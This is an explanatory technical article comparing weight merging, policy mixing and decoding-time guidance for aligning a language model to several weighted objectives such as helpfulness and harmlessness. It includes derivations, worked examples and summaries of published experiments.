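# Guiding one frozen language model, mixing several aligned models, or merging their weights: cost, extensibility and alignment fidelity compared

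## The problem and the formula the three routes share

Multi-objective alignment is the task of getting a language model to write replies that do well on several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, in a balance that can differ between users. These qualities conflict. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) tested a model with a question about animals to hunt for fun, using three weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed game from ducks to bears. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local law. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. A hunter and the operator of a chatbot for schools would want different replies.

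Developers can set the balance before training and ship the same model to everyone. Three families of methods let the balance be set when the model is in use, and all three start from the same formula.

### One compromise for everyone

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a simple case against the single balance. Suppose 60% of the people who judge replies prefer directness and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on the pooled judgements pushes the model towards directness, so it suits the 40% badly every time they use it. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a poor fit on all three.

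Real preferences do spread out in this way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four model-generated replies to each. Three of the four were curated: two expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, and one struck a balance. Within every country, people's choices covered the whole range of values. The researchers then scored 21 language models on the same prompts. The models' English replies fell almost entirely in one corner of that range, matching 41% of the human scores. That figure depends on two broad dimensions of value and on an automatic judge that agreed with the hand-made labels 80 to 91% of the time. The study is good evidence that people differ, but much weaker evidence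 that adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness would satisfy them, because that adjustment can only reweight qualities that somebody has already built a way to measure.

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in April 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference", and it announced a choice of several default personalities. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object in *Rewarded soups* that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the decision to engineers, who must guess what users will want and cannot easily revise the guess when preferences change.

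An adjustable balance is useful even to a developer who wants only one final model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a developer often cannot specify suitable weights before seeing how the resulting models behave.

### Policies, rewards and the penalty for straying

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens generated so far, it computes a number, called a next-token logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probability of each token. The probability of a finished reply y, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, a probability distribution over actions is called a policy, so a language model is a policy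 over replies.

Each objective i has its own reward function, R_i(x,y), which produces the score. This function is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to give a finished reply a single number. The preference vector w = (w_1, …, w_M) holds one non-negative weight for each of the M objectives, and the weights sum to one.

Training often starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions, called the reference policy π_ref. It can adjust a small adapter instead of every parameter in the model. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only these two matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Rame and colleagues used adapters for their language-model experiments.

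Maximising the reward alone would go badly, since a reward model makes mistakes and a strong optimiser finds them. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference:

maximise over π:  E[R_i(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over replies y drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same replies. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on replies that are unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be sound; without it, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies that exploit the reward model's errors.

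This problem has an exact solution:

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R_i(x,y)/β) / Z_i(x)

Dividing by Z_i(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) gives the derivation. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − R_i/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm, and adding and subtracting log Z_i(x), turns that average into KL(π ‖ π_i) − log Z_i(x). Since log Z_i(x) does not depend on π, the minimum is where the KL term is zero, which is when π equals π_i.

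So the best policy is the reference with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A reply with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward. A small β shifts the policy strongly towards high-reward replies, while a large β keeps it close to the reference. This solution assumes that π can be any distribution, and a network trained for a finite time only approximates it.

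Solving the formula for the reward gives R_i(x,y) = β log(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_i(x). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) bases its account of training without a separate reward model on this step. An aligned model and its reference therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so anyone who has both models can use that reward to compare replies to the same prompt without access to the reward model.

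### Retraining for every preference vector

The direct way to serve a preference vector is to train a model on the objective above, with the weighted reward w_1R_1 + … + w_MR_M in place of R_i. This is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, or MORLHF. *MetaAligner* (2024) writes its training objective in this form, including the KL term. Each run yields one model for one preference vector, and each model is one point on a plot of the objectives' average rewards. Researchers judge these points against the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can rise without another falling. As Lee and colleagues note, a policy that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive lies on the front. With a KL penalty, the comparison is limited to policies that stray no further from the reference.

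The compute MORLHF needs grows with the number of preference vectors, because it trains a separate model for each. For one pair of objectives and a model of 7 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 GPU hours for eleven runs, one for every step of 0.1 in the weights. Training one model per objective, as rewarded soups does before it merges the weights, took 18.53 GPU hours. A hundred GPU hours is not much, but the same spacing gives 66 preference vectors for three objectives and 286 for four, which would take roughly 610 and 2,650 GPU hours at the same compute per run. Larger models would need even more. A coarser grid would reduce the number of runs but may serve some users poorly, because Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in preference can change the best solution considerably. The provider must also store, test and serve all these models, and retrain them all whenever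 it adds an objective or improves a reward model.

How many models a provider needs is debatable. Kim and colleagues proved that a policy trained for one preference vector is also nearly optimal for others close to it. Their algorithm, PALM, searches for a small set of policies that includes, for every weighting, one whose weighted reward is within a stated tolerance of the optimum. The user therefore gets something close to the requested balance. On four tasks, the sets contained three to six policies. One task had a grid of 14,911 candidate weightings, and PALM optimised a policy for only 11 or 12 of them. Lee and colleagues instead trained a single model, in 8.95 GPU hours, to take the preference vector as part of its prompt. Both results weaken the claim that training for many preferences must be prohibitively expensive, but not the case against plain MORLHF, which needs one run for each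 vector.

MORLHF remains the natural baseline because it optimises the requested mixture directly, but other methods can outscore it. Rame and colleagues point out that training on a weighted sum can end in a poor solution even when the weights are exactly right, because the objectives' gradients conflict or their rewards vary on different scales. A method that scores above MORLHF in an experiment has therefore beaten a particular training run, and the true optimum may be higher than both scores.

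### Reusing the single-objective solutions

MORLHF treats each preference vector as a fresh problem, although the solutions are closely related. Putting the weighted reward into the exact solution gives the best policy for w:

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((w_1R_1(x,y) + … + w_MR_M(x,y))/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Because the weights sum to one, π_ref is the product of its own powers π_ref^(w_1) × … × π_ref^(w_M). Each power can join the exponential of its own objective, which makes the right-hand side a product of terms [π_ref exp(R_i/β)]^(w_i). The bracket is the single-objective solution π_i without its constant Z_i(x), so

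π_w(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^(w_1) × … × π_M(y|x)^(w_M)

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) derive this identity in *MAVIS*. It means that the best policy for any weighting of the objectives is a weighted geometric mean of the best policies for each objective alone. In principle, either the M specialised models or the reference model and the M rewards are therefore enough to serve every preference vector without further training.

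The identity holds only if the models share the same reference model and the same β. If the second model were trained with half the β of the first, its reward would count twice as much in the product, so equal weights would combine the two rewards in a 1:2 ratio.

For example, suppose there are three possible replies, where A is a full and blunt answer, B is a refusal, and C is an answer with sensible precautions. They are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. Objective 1 is helpfulness and objective 2 is harmlessness. The exponentiated rewards, exp(R_1) and exp(R_2), are (9, 1, 4) and (1, 9, 4) for A, B and C.

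| Reply | exp(R_1) | exp(R_2) | π_1 | π_2 | Geometric mean of the two exponentials | Target π_w at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 4 | 0.4 |

The helpful model gives A the highest probability, and the harmless model gives B the highest. With equal weights the target is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the compromise reply C becomes the most likely of the three, although it is neither model's most likely reply. A geometric mean favours a reply that has a moderate probability under both models over one that is very unlikely under either. An ordinary average of the two models' probabilities gives about (0.36, 0.36, 0.29) and leaves C last. Averaging in this way is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which model answers.

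The target does not always choose C because the added KL penalty would outweigh the gain in reward. Always writing C would earn the highest weighted reward, log 4 ≈ 1.39, but incur a KL penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10, for a net value of 0.29. The target earns a reward of about 1.21 with a penalty of only 0.01, for a net value of 1.20. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the share of C rises to 0.47. C ranks first when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.37 and 0.63; A ranks first above that range, and B below it.

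The table is easy to fill in by hand with three replies. Real replies are sequences of tokens, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^44 ten-token sequences. No computer can score them all to find the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so Carleton and colleagues reject direct use of the whole-reply formula. A practical method has to produce the reply one token at a time and approximate the target as it goes.

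### Where the routes combine the objectives

Weight merging combines the objectives in the parameters. Rewarded soups, its main example, averages the weights of the specialised models and runs the result as one model. Policy mixing combines the objectives in the predictions. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), described by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, runs the specialised models side by side and chooses each token from their weighted log-probabilities. Guidance combines the objectives in the scores added to a frozen model. Reward or value models rate the possible next tokens, and the weighted ratings shift the frozen model's probabilities.

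In practice, the three routes differ in how much computation and memory they need, both in training and for each token a user receives. They also differ in how much work it takes to add an objective or replace one whose reward model has improved, and in how faithfully the replies follow the requested preference vector.

The answer to the last question depends partly on the scale of the rewards, which no method controls. Doubling the scale of one reward has the same effect on π_w as doubling its weight relative to the others, so equal weights need not mean equal influence. Kim and colleagues note that a user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may ask for (0.75, 0.25) and still get behaviour they did not intend. They also asked a system that used MOD whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With equal weights, it gave almost the same reply as with all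 the weight on the second objective, but with weights of about (0.70, 0.30), its reply resembled neither extreme.

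## The case for merging weights

Weight merging has the simplest end product of the three approaches, a single language model of the usual size that takes the usual amount of compute to run. Averaging the parameters of two networks often produces a model that behaves like a compromise between them, if both began as the same network. This is not guaranteed, because a network passes its input through dozens of layers of multiplications and non-linear functions.

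### The recipe

Rame and colleagues start rewarded soups from a single model that already follows instructions. They make one copy of it per objective and train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward R_i, changing nothing else between runs. This gives the specialists, with parameters θ_1, …, θ_M. The runs exchange no information, so different machines or organisations can carry them out at different times. The merged model is

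θ = λ_1θ_1 + … + λ_Mθ_M

where the merging coefficients λ_i are non-negative and sum to one. If some parameter is 0.30 in one specialist and 0.34 in the other, equal coefficients make it 0.32.

The simplest way to choose the merging coefficients is to copy the preference vector, setting λ_i = w_i, so that θ = Σ w_iθ_i. Alternatively, the developer can build merged models for many coefficient vectors, have each one answer a set of validation prompts, and keep the one that scores best on the user's reward. This search requires generating and scoring text but no training. When every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same objectives, the developer can use one search for all users. Once each merged model has an average score on each objective, the developer can find the best one for a new preference vector by computing the weighted sum of each model's scores.

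With LoRA adapters, each specialist's weight matrix is the original matrix W_0 plus a product of two thin matrices, B_iA_i. Averaging the full matrices with coefficients λ_i that sum to one gives W_0 + λ_1B_1A_1 + … + λ_MB_MA_M. If the B and A matrices are averaged separately instead, two adapters with equal coefficients give (B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2)/4, which includes the products B_1A_2 and B_2A_1 that neither training run used.

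### Why a common starting point matters

Two networks have linear mode connectivity when performance does not drop along the straight line between their parameters. Networks trained from scratch usually lack it, partly because the order of units inside a layer is arbitrary. Unit 5 of one network may do the same job as unit 90 of another, so averaging their weights combines unrelated units. Specialists that share a starting point begin with their units in the same order, and fine-tuning moves their weights only a short way from that point. Longer training might move them further apart, so Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs on two tasks and found that averaging still worked.

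Earlier work defined the property for a single measure of performance. Rame and colleagues extend it to several rewards. Writing R_k(θ) for the average reward k earned by a model with parameters θ, their first hypothesis is that for every objective k and every choice of coefficients

R_k(λ_1θ_1 + … + λ_Mθ_M) ≥ λ_1R_k(θ_1) + … + λ_MR_k(θ_M)

The right-hand side is what a provider would get by picking one specialist at random for each prompt, with probabilities λ_i. The hypothesis therefore requires only that merging do at least as well as this random choice.

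Their second, much stronger hypothesis is that the merged models cover the whole Pareto front, meaning each best possible trade-off can be reached with some set of coefficients. If so, every user whose reward is a weighted sum of the objectives has an optimal merged model. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so the researchers could test this hypothesis only against MORLHF, the retraining baseline.

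They also prove a guarantee for a simplified case. Suppose that each reward falls off as a quadratic around its own specialist:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i measures how steeply reward i drops as the parameters move away from θ_i. The weighted reward is highest at a merged model whose coefficients are proportional to w_iη_i. So even in this ideal case, using the preference weights as merging coefficients is optimal only if all the rewards drop equally steeply. If helpfulness drops three times as steeply as harmlessness, a user who values them equally needs coefficients of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness.

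In a more realistic version, the steepness differs from parameter to parameter. The best model would then use a different coefficient for each parameter, whereas rewarded soups has one for each specialist. Let ρ be the largest ratio, over all parameters, between the steepness of the two rewards. If both specialists have the same lead Δ on their own objective, the bound for equal preferences simplifies to a loss of at most

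(Δ/4) × ((ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1))²

Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The halfway merge scores 0.75 on both, compared with 0.5 for the coin toss. The best possible average score is at most 0.78 if ρ is 2 and at most 0.92 if ρ is 10, so merging can beat the coin toss and still fall well short of the optimum. The proof assumes that the rewards are quadratic over the whole distance between the specialists and that each specialist exactly maximizes its own reward. Neither assumption is certain to hold for a language model trained for a limited time under a KL penalty.

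### The original experiments

*Rewarded soups* dates from 2023, and its language model, LLaMA-7B, is small by current standards. Rame and colleagues started from a version tuned to follow instructions and trained adapters on it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Replies were only 16 to 32 tokens long. The tasks were summarising Reuters news, summarising Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. Each task had two reward models, and another experiment on the assistant task averaged the weights of four specialists.

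In these two-reward tests, the merged models scored above the straight line between the specialists, as the first hypothesis predicts. On the two summarisation tasks, the researchers also trained MORLHF models across a range of weightings and compared the two methods' fronts by the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. With only two training runs, rewarded soups came close to MORLHF, which needed a run for each weighting. Rewarded soups left an area of 0.367 on Reuters news, against 0.340 for MORLHF, and 1.176 on Reddit, against 1.186.

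An article about vigilante mobs in Malawi hunting suspected vampires shows the effect of the coefficient. The output of the model specialized for completeness mentioned the killings, the United Nations, the US embassy and the no-go zones. The output of the model specialized for faithfulness to the article was only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As the coefficient moved from the first model to the second, most of the details dropped out, but the sentences stayed grammatical.

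These text experiments are a weak test of conflicting objectives. Completeness and faithfulness do conflict in a summary, but on the other tasks the reward models all judged roughly the same thing, whether a reply was adequate, and differed mainly in architecture and training. None of the experiments tested a helpfulness reward against a harmlessness reward.

Outside text, merging matched or beat training on weighted sums of rewards in some tests and did worse in others. For image captions, the researchers trained specialists on standard measures of overlap with human captions. Merging the BLEU1 and ROUGE specialists gave the same area as weighted-sum training, 0.140, and using the preference vector as the merging coefficients was close to the best choice. With METEOR, whose specialist did worse on the other measures, weighted-sum training did better. For image generation with a diffusion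 model of 2.2 billion parameters, merging beat weighted-sum training on two aesthetic rewards. It did worse when the researchers added a detector of unsafe images, whose score tended to rise as image quality fell. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, with one reward for speed alone and another that also penalised large movements, weighted-sum training at equal weights did slightly better than merging.

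Rame and colleagues conclude that merging gains most when the rewards are similar and is likely to do worse when they are fully opposed. They reason that opposed rewards move the specialists further apart and make the steepness ratio ρ larger, which loosens the guarantee. Helpfulness and harmlessness are closer to fully opposed than two measures of caption quality are.

### Averaging weights is not averaging logits

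The optimal policy for a preference vector is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' policies, which amounts to averaging their logits. The main objection to merging is that it averages the specialists' weights instead.

Merging and policy mixing agree exactly when the network is linear in the parameters that differ. Shi and colleagues give the example of specialists that differ only in a linear last layer, a matrix W_i that turns the final internal vector h into next-token logits. Since (λ_1W_1 + λ_2W_2)h = λ_1W_1h + λ_2W_2h, averaging the matrices averages the logits, so both methods give the same next-token probabilities.

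For changes deeper in the network the agreement is only approximate. Writing f(θ) for the logits and θ for the merged parameters, each specialist's logits are

f(θ_i) = f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ_i − θ) + terms of second order in the distance

If we expand each specialist's logits around the averaged weights θ, multiply each expansion by its merging coefficient λ_i and add them up, the first-order terms cancel because the weighted differences θ_i − θ sum to zero. The weighted average of the specialists' logits therefore equals the merged model's logits up to second-order terms, so halving the distance between the specialists cuts the error to about a quarter. Rame and colleagues adapt this argument from earlier work to explain why merging succeeds when specialists remain close.

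A logit that is the product ab of two parameters is enough to show the second-order error. For two models merged with equal coefficients, the logit of the merged model exceeds the average of the two logits by

−(a_1 − a_2)(b_1 − b_2)/4

The earlier example had three replies: A, the blunt answer; B, the refusal; and C, the answer with precautions. Suppose the logits of A and B are ordinary parameters, which averaging handles correctly. C's logit must be ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in both specialists. The helpful model could reach it with a = b = s and the harmless model with a = b = −s, where s = √(ln 4) ≈ 1.18.

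| Model | a | b | Logit of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful specialist | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Harmless specialist | −1.18 | −1.18 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Average of the logits (the target) | | | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| Average of the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The specialists agree completely about C, but merging their weights turns it from the most likely reply into the least likely and raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.43 each.

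Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain products of this kind. An attention layer computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, each produced by its own matrix. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves every product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But if another specialist has nearly the same matrices with the original signs, an equal merge cancels them, and the layer attends to every token equally. Even with coefficients of 0.3 on the reversed model and 0.7 on the other, the attention scores shrink to (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16 of their original size.

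Shi and colleagues took two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and one for factuality, and reversed the signs in the last two layers of one of them. This did not change how either model behaved on its own. Merging had performed about as well as mixing the models' predictions before the reversal, but it lagged noticeably behind afterwards.

They also prove, in Theorem 2 of their paper, that under the usual KL penalty there are a network, rewards and a preference vector for which no merged model is the optimal policy, so a better search over the coefficients cannot find one. The theorem extends to most other penalties of the same family.

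The proof uses three possible replies and three rewards. Reward i gives 1 to reply i and 0 to the others, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. The network has two layers, and specialist i uses only its own hidden unit, with a weight of 1 in each layer. Merging multiplies both weights by the coefficient λ_i, so the merged logits are λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3². For the preference vector (0, 1/3, 2/3), the optimal logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t is free because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the policy. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits. The sum of the roots is smallest at t = 0, where it is 0 + 0.58 + 0.82 ≈ 1.39, but the coefficients must sum to 1, so no coefficients produce the optimal policy.

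In this example, the merged policy is close to optimal. Copying the preference vector gives the replies probabilities of (0.27, 0.30, 0.42), compared with (0.23, 0.32, 0.45) at the optimum. The merged policy scores 0.365 after subtracting the KL penalty, compared with 0.333 for the reference and 0.370 for the optimum, so merging achieves about 87% of the available gain.

The theorem shows only that merging can fail. The sign reversal was a deliberate edit, and training from a common start is unlikely to produce one. In the three-reply example, if both specialists start at a = 0.5 and b = 0, C has a logit of 0, as in the reference. Training must raise ab in both. Because a is positive, the gradient increases b, and once b is positive, the gradient increases a too, so both specialists end with a and b positive. They may still end at different points, say (1.5, 0.92) and (0.92, 1.5). The merged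 model then gives C a logit of 1.47 and a probability of 0.42, close to the target of 0.40.

This reply works against sign reversals, but its scope is limited because it depends on the specialists staying close, which no theorem guarantees. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear mode connectivity is an empirical finding without full theoretical backing. Where their merged models did worse than weighted-sum training, the cause was conflicting rewards in ordinary training runs, and nobody had tampered with the parameters. The more realistic worry is that a merged model loses quality at weightings between the specialists, especially when a user asks for an even balance of opposed objectives.

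### Contradictory preferences and human judges

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied merging to three pairs of conflicting preferences: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, brief or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. The team trained one specialist for each of the six preferences, starting from Tulu-7B, an instruction-following model, and using preference labels from GPT-4. A user picks one option from each pair, and the system merges the three matching specialists. Six specialists therefore serve eight combinations, and with ten pairs, 20 specialists would serve 1,024.

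The main alternative to merging was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the desired combination written in its prompt. The researchers compared every method with five others on 50 test questions per combination, leaving out ties. With GPT-4 as judge, the merged models won 55.2% of their comparisons on average and the prompted model won 52.5%. With 24 crowdworkers as judges, the merged models won 55.3% and the prompted model 58.7%, and the merged models won only 43.8% of direct comparisons between the two. The crowdworkers' judgments deserve more weight because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. Still, the crowdworkers preferred the merged models in 62.5% of comparisons with the untrained base model given the same preferences in its prompt.

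Merging combined models specialized for conflicting preferences into one that people found useful, though training on the combinations worked better. The test did not measure finer control, because each preference was either on or off, with no intermediate setting such as 70% brevity.

### Better coefficients and better specialists

Shi and colleagues warn that the relationship between a preference vector and the best merging coefficients is complicated, even where a good merge exists. The quadratic case above shows why. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each parameter its own coefficient, based on how sensitive the reward is to that parameter, but this sensitivity is difficult to estimate for billions of parameters.

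*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) describes several later methods that address the problem in other ways. Pareto Merging (2025) replaces the fixed rule λ = w with a compact learned structure that turns a preference vector into a merged model. TIES (2023) deals with parameters that different specialists have moved in opposite directions. Preference Vector (2026) builds each component from the difference between the results of two training runs, one towards a preference and one towards its opposite.

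Bone Soups (2025) trains each specialist on a mixture of rewards, rather than a single reward, before merging. The captioning experiments in *Rewarded soups* had already suggested that this could help. Adding a third model, trained on equally weighted rewards, improved the front, probably because it gave the merge an intermediate point between two distant specialists. The improvement also meant that the original merged models had not covered the whole Pareto front, contrary to the second hypothesis.

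Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found a related weakness in specialists, which did poorly on the reward they had not trained on. They tested two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on helpfulness against harmlessness and on two qualities of summaries. Their method trains one model that reads the preference vector in its prompt. At similar training compute, its front lay beyond that of rewarded soups on both tasks and at both sizes. They also merged specialists trained with online DPO, in which the model generates pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. This soup had the highest score on each single objective and the widest range, but its compromises were worse than the prompted model's, which the researchers attributed to the specialists' weakness on the other reward.

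Conditional language policies (CLP), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, address this by jointly training the parameters that are later merged. According to Gupta and colleagues, CLP keeps some parameters separate for each objective, as rewarded soups does, but draws new objective weights during training and optimises all the objectives together under those weights. The objectives can share the remaining parameters, which reduces the number to train with little loss of performance. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the objective weights act on the model's attention layers. Training therefore covers mixtures similar to the merged model, instead of leaving them untested until two separately trained specialists are combined.

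LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, applies this idea to current models. It keeps the base model frozen and trains one adapter for each objective. For each training prompt, it takes a preference vector, mixes the adapters in those proportions, and generates a group of replies from the mixture. It scores every reply on every objective and rescales each objective's scores within the group, so that no reward dominates because its numbers are larger. It then weights the rescaled scores by the same preference vector and updates the adapters. Training starts with equal weights and gradually covers a wider range of preferences. After training, the preference vector is the right choice of mixing coefficients because the adapters were trained with the two set equal.

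Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on four models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. One task set helpfulness against harmlessness, and the other set correct mathematics against following formatting instructions. They measured the area of score combinations that each method's models match or exceed, where larger is better. LambdaMix covered a larger area than every merging baseline, including plain averaging of separately trained adapters, on both tasks and all four models. On Qwen3.5-9B, with equal weights on the two objectives, it scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for a model trained specifically for that balance. Across eleven preference vectors spaced evenly from one extreme to the other, raising an objective's weight lowered its average score only once.

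An ablation on the same model tested whether the joint training was responsible. With the architecture and starting point fixed, the researchers varied only the adapter mixture during training, or only the reward weights. Both versions covered less area and gave users a narrower range than varying the two together. LambdaMix thus gets better compromises by giving up independent training runs, one of the attractions of rewarded soups. Because its adapters are trained to work together, a provider cannot simply add one trained separately.

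## The case for mixing the predictions of several models

Unlike LambdaMix, policy mixing keeps the training runs independent. It combines the specialists' predictions rather than averaging their parameters, so a sign reversal that would ruin a merge doesn't affect the mix. Mixing also works without the reward models. Shi and colleagues designed MOD for someone who has the reference policy, the specialists and a preference vector, but no access to the rewards.

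### Recovering the rewards from the models

Under the KL penalty, the reward R_i(x,y) equals β log(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Shi and colleagues extend this to f-divergences, a family of penalties each defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The penalty is β times the average of f(u) over replies drawn from the reference, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty, also called reverse KL to distinguish it from forward KL, which swaps the two policies.

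At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the objective. Reward minus marginal penalty must therefore be equal for all replies, which gives

R_i(x,y) = β f′(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β Z_i(x)

where f′ is the slope of f and Z_i(x) is the same for every reply. Adding up these rewards with the preference weights and solving for the policy gives the general rule:

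π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹( w_1 f′(u_1) + … + w_M f′(u_M) − Z(x) )

Here u_i is specialist i's ratio to the reference, and (f′)⁻¹ turns a slope back into a ratio. β cancels because all the specialists were trained with the same value.

### Why the penalty needs a barrier

The rule works only if each specialist still gives some probability to every reply that the reference could write. A reply with zero probability carries no trace of how good or bad it was. The property that prevents this is a barrier: f is a barrier function if its slope has no finite value at u = 0. A strong-barrier function is also continuously differentiable and strongly convex, so its slope rises steadily and each slope corresponds to a single ratio. (The KL function u log u is strongly convex only while u stays below some limit, which is enough when the number of replies is finite.)

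| Penalty | f(u) | Slope f′(u) | Slope as u approaches 0 | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | falls without limit | yes |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | falls without limit | yes |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2 | no |
| Total variation | half the distance from u to 1 | −1/2 below 1, 1/2 above | −1/2 | no |

A large enough difference in reward pushes a reply's probability to zero unless there is a barrier, which ensures that removing the last bit of that probability always loses more than it gains.

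Shi and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example that has four replies and no penalty. Reply 1 earns 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, and reply 2 earns the reverse. One of replies 3 and 4 earns 1/2 on both objectives, and the other earns 0 on both. At equal weights, the one that earns 1/2 is the best choice, because replies 1 and 2 both average 0. But the first specialist always writes reply 1 and the second always writes reply 2, whichever of replies 3 and 4 is better, so nobody can tell from the specialists which of those two to pick. Any fixed way of choosing earns at most 1/4 in one of the two cases, although the best reply earns 1/2.

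Their Theorem 3 generalizes this. If the penalty has no barrier and there are at least four replies and at least two objectives, then for any method of combining the trained models, there are rewards that make it fall short by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorem applies to both merging and mixing, since they use only the trained models, but not to methods that can still use the rewards.

Adding a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference solves the problem in this example. The first specialist now gives the good middle reply a probability of 0.29 and the worthless one 0.17, and an equal mix ranks the good one first at 0.35. With β = 0.1, the first specialist still gives the good middle reply a higher probability than the worthless one, but both probabilities are small, at about 1 in 150 and 1 in 22,000. A mix then depends on the ratio between them, which may not be accurate because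 training by sampling rarely produces either reply.

### From whole replies to the next token

Computing Z(x) would require scoring every possible reply. Shi and colleagues avoid it by looking for a single good reply instead of a full distribution. They ask for the reply that is most likely under the reference among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. For a strong-barrier f, they prove that the reply with the highest value of

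π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹( w_1 f′(u_1) + … + w_M f′(u_M) )

solves this problem for some threshold. The proof is short. The score rises with both the reference probability and the weighted reward, so a reply with a higher reference probability and at least the same reward would have scored higher. The guarantee is modest, because the threshold is simply whatever reward the winner turns out to have. It excludes replies that lose on both counts, but the user cannot set the threshold in advance.

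Under reverse KL the score becomes very simple. The weighted sum of the slopes is the log of π_1^(w_1) × … × π_M^(w_M)/π_ref, plus 1. Inverting the slope leaves the product divided by π_ref, and the π_ref in front cancels the division. The winner is therefore the most likely reply under the target policy π_w. Searching all replies for it is still impossible, so MOD applies the score to one token at a time. With y_<t standing for the tokens already written, it chooses the token s with the highest

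w_1 log π_1(s|x, y_<t) + … + w_M log π_M(s|x, y_<t)

A weighted sum of the logits gives the same choice, because each model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by a constant. The reference model no longer appears in the calculation, so the provider doesn't need to run it.

The three replies from the earlier example show why the method averages log-probabilities. A is the blunt answer, B is the refusal, C is the answer with precautions, and the weights are equal.

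| Reply | log π_1 | log π_2 | Average of the logs | Probability from the logs | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.44 | −2.64 | −1.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| B | −2.64 | −0.44 | −1.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| C | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

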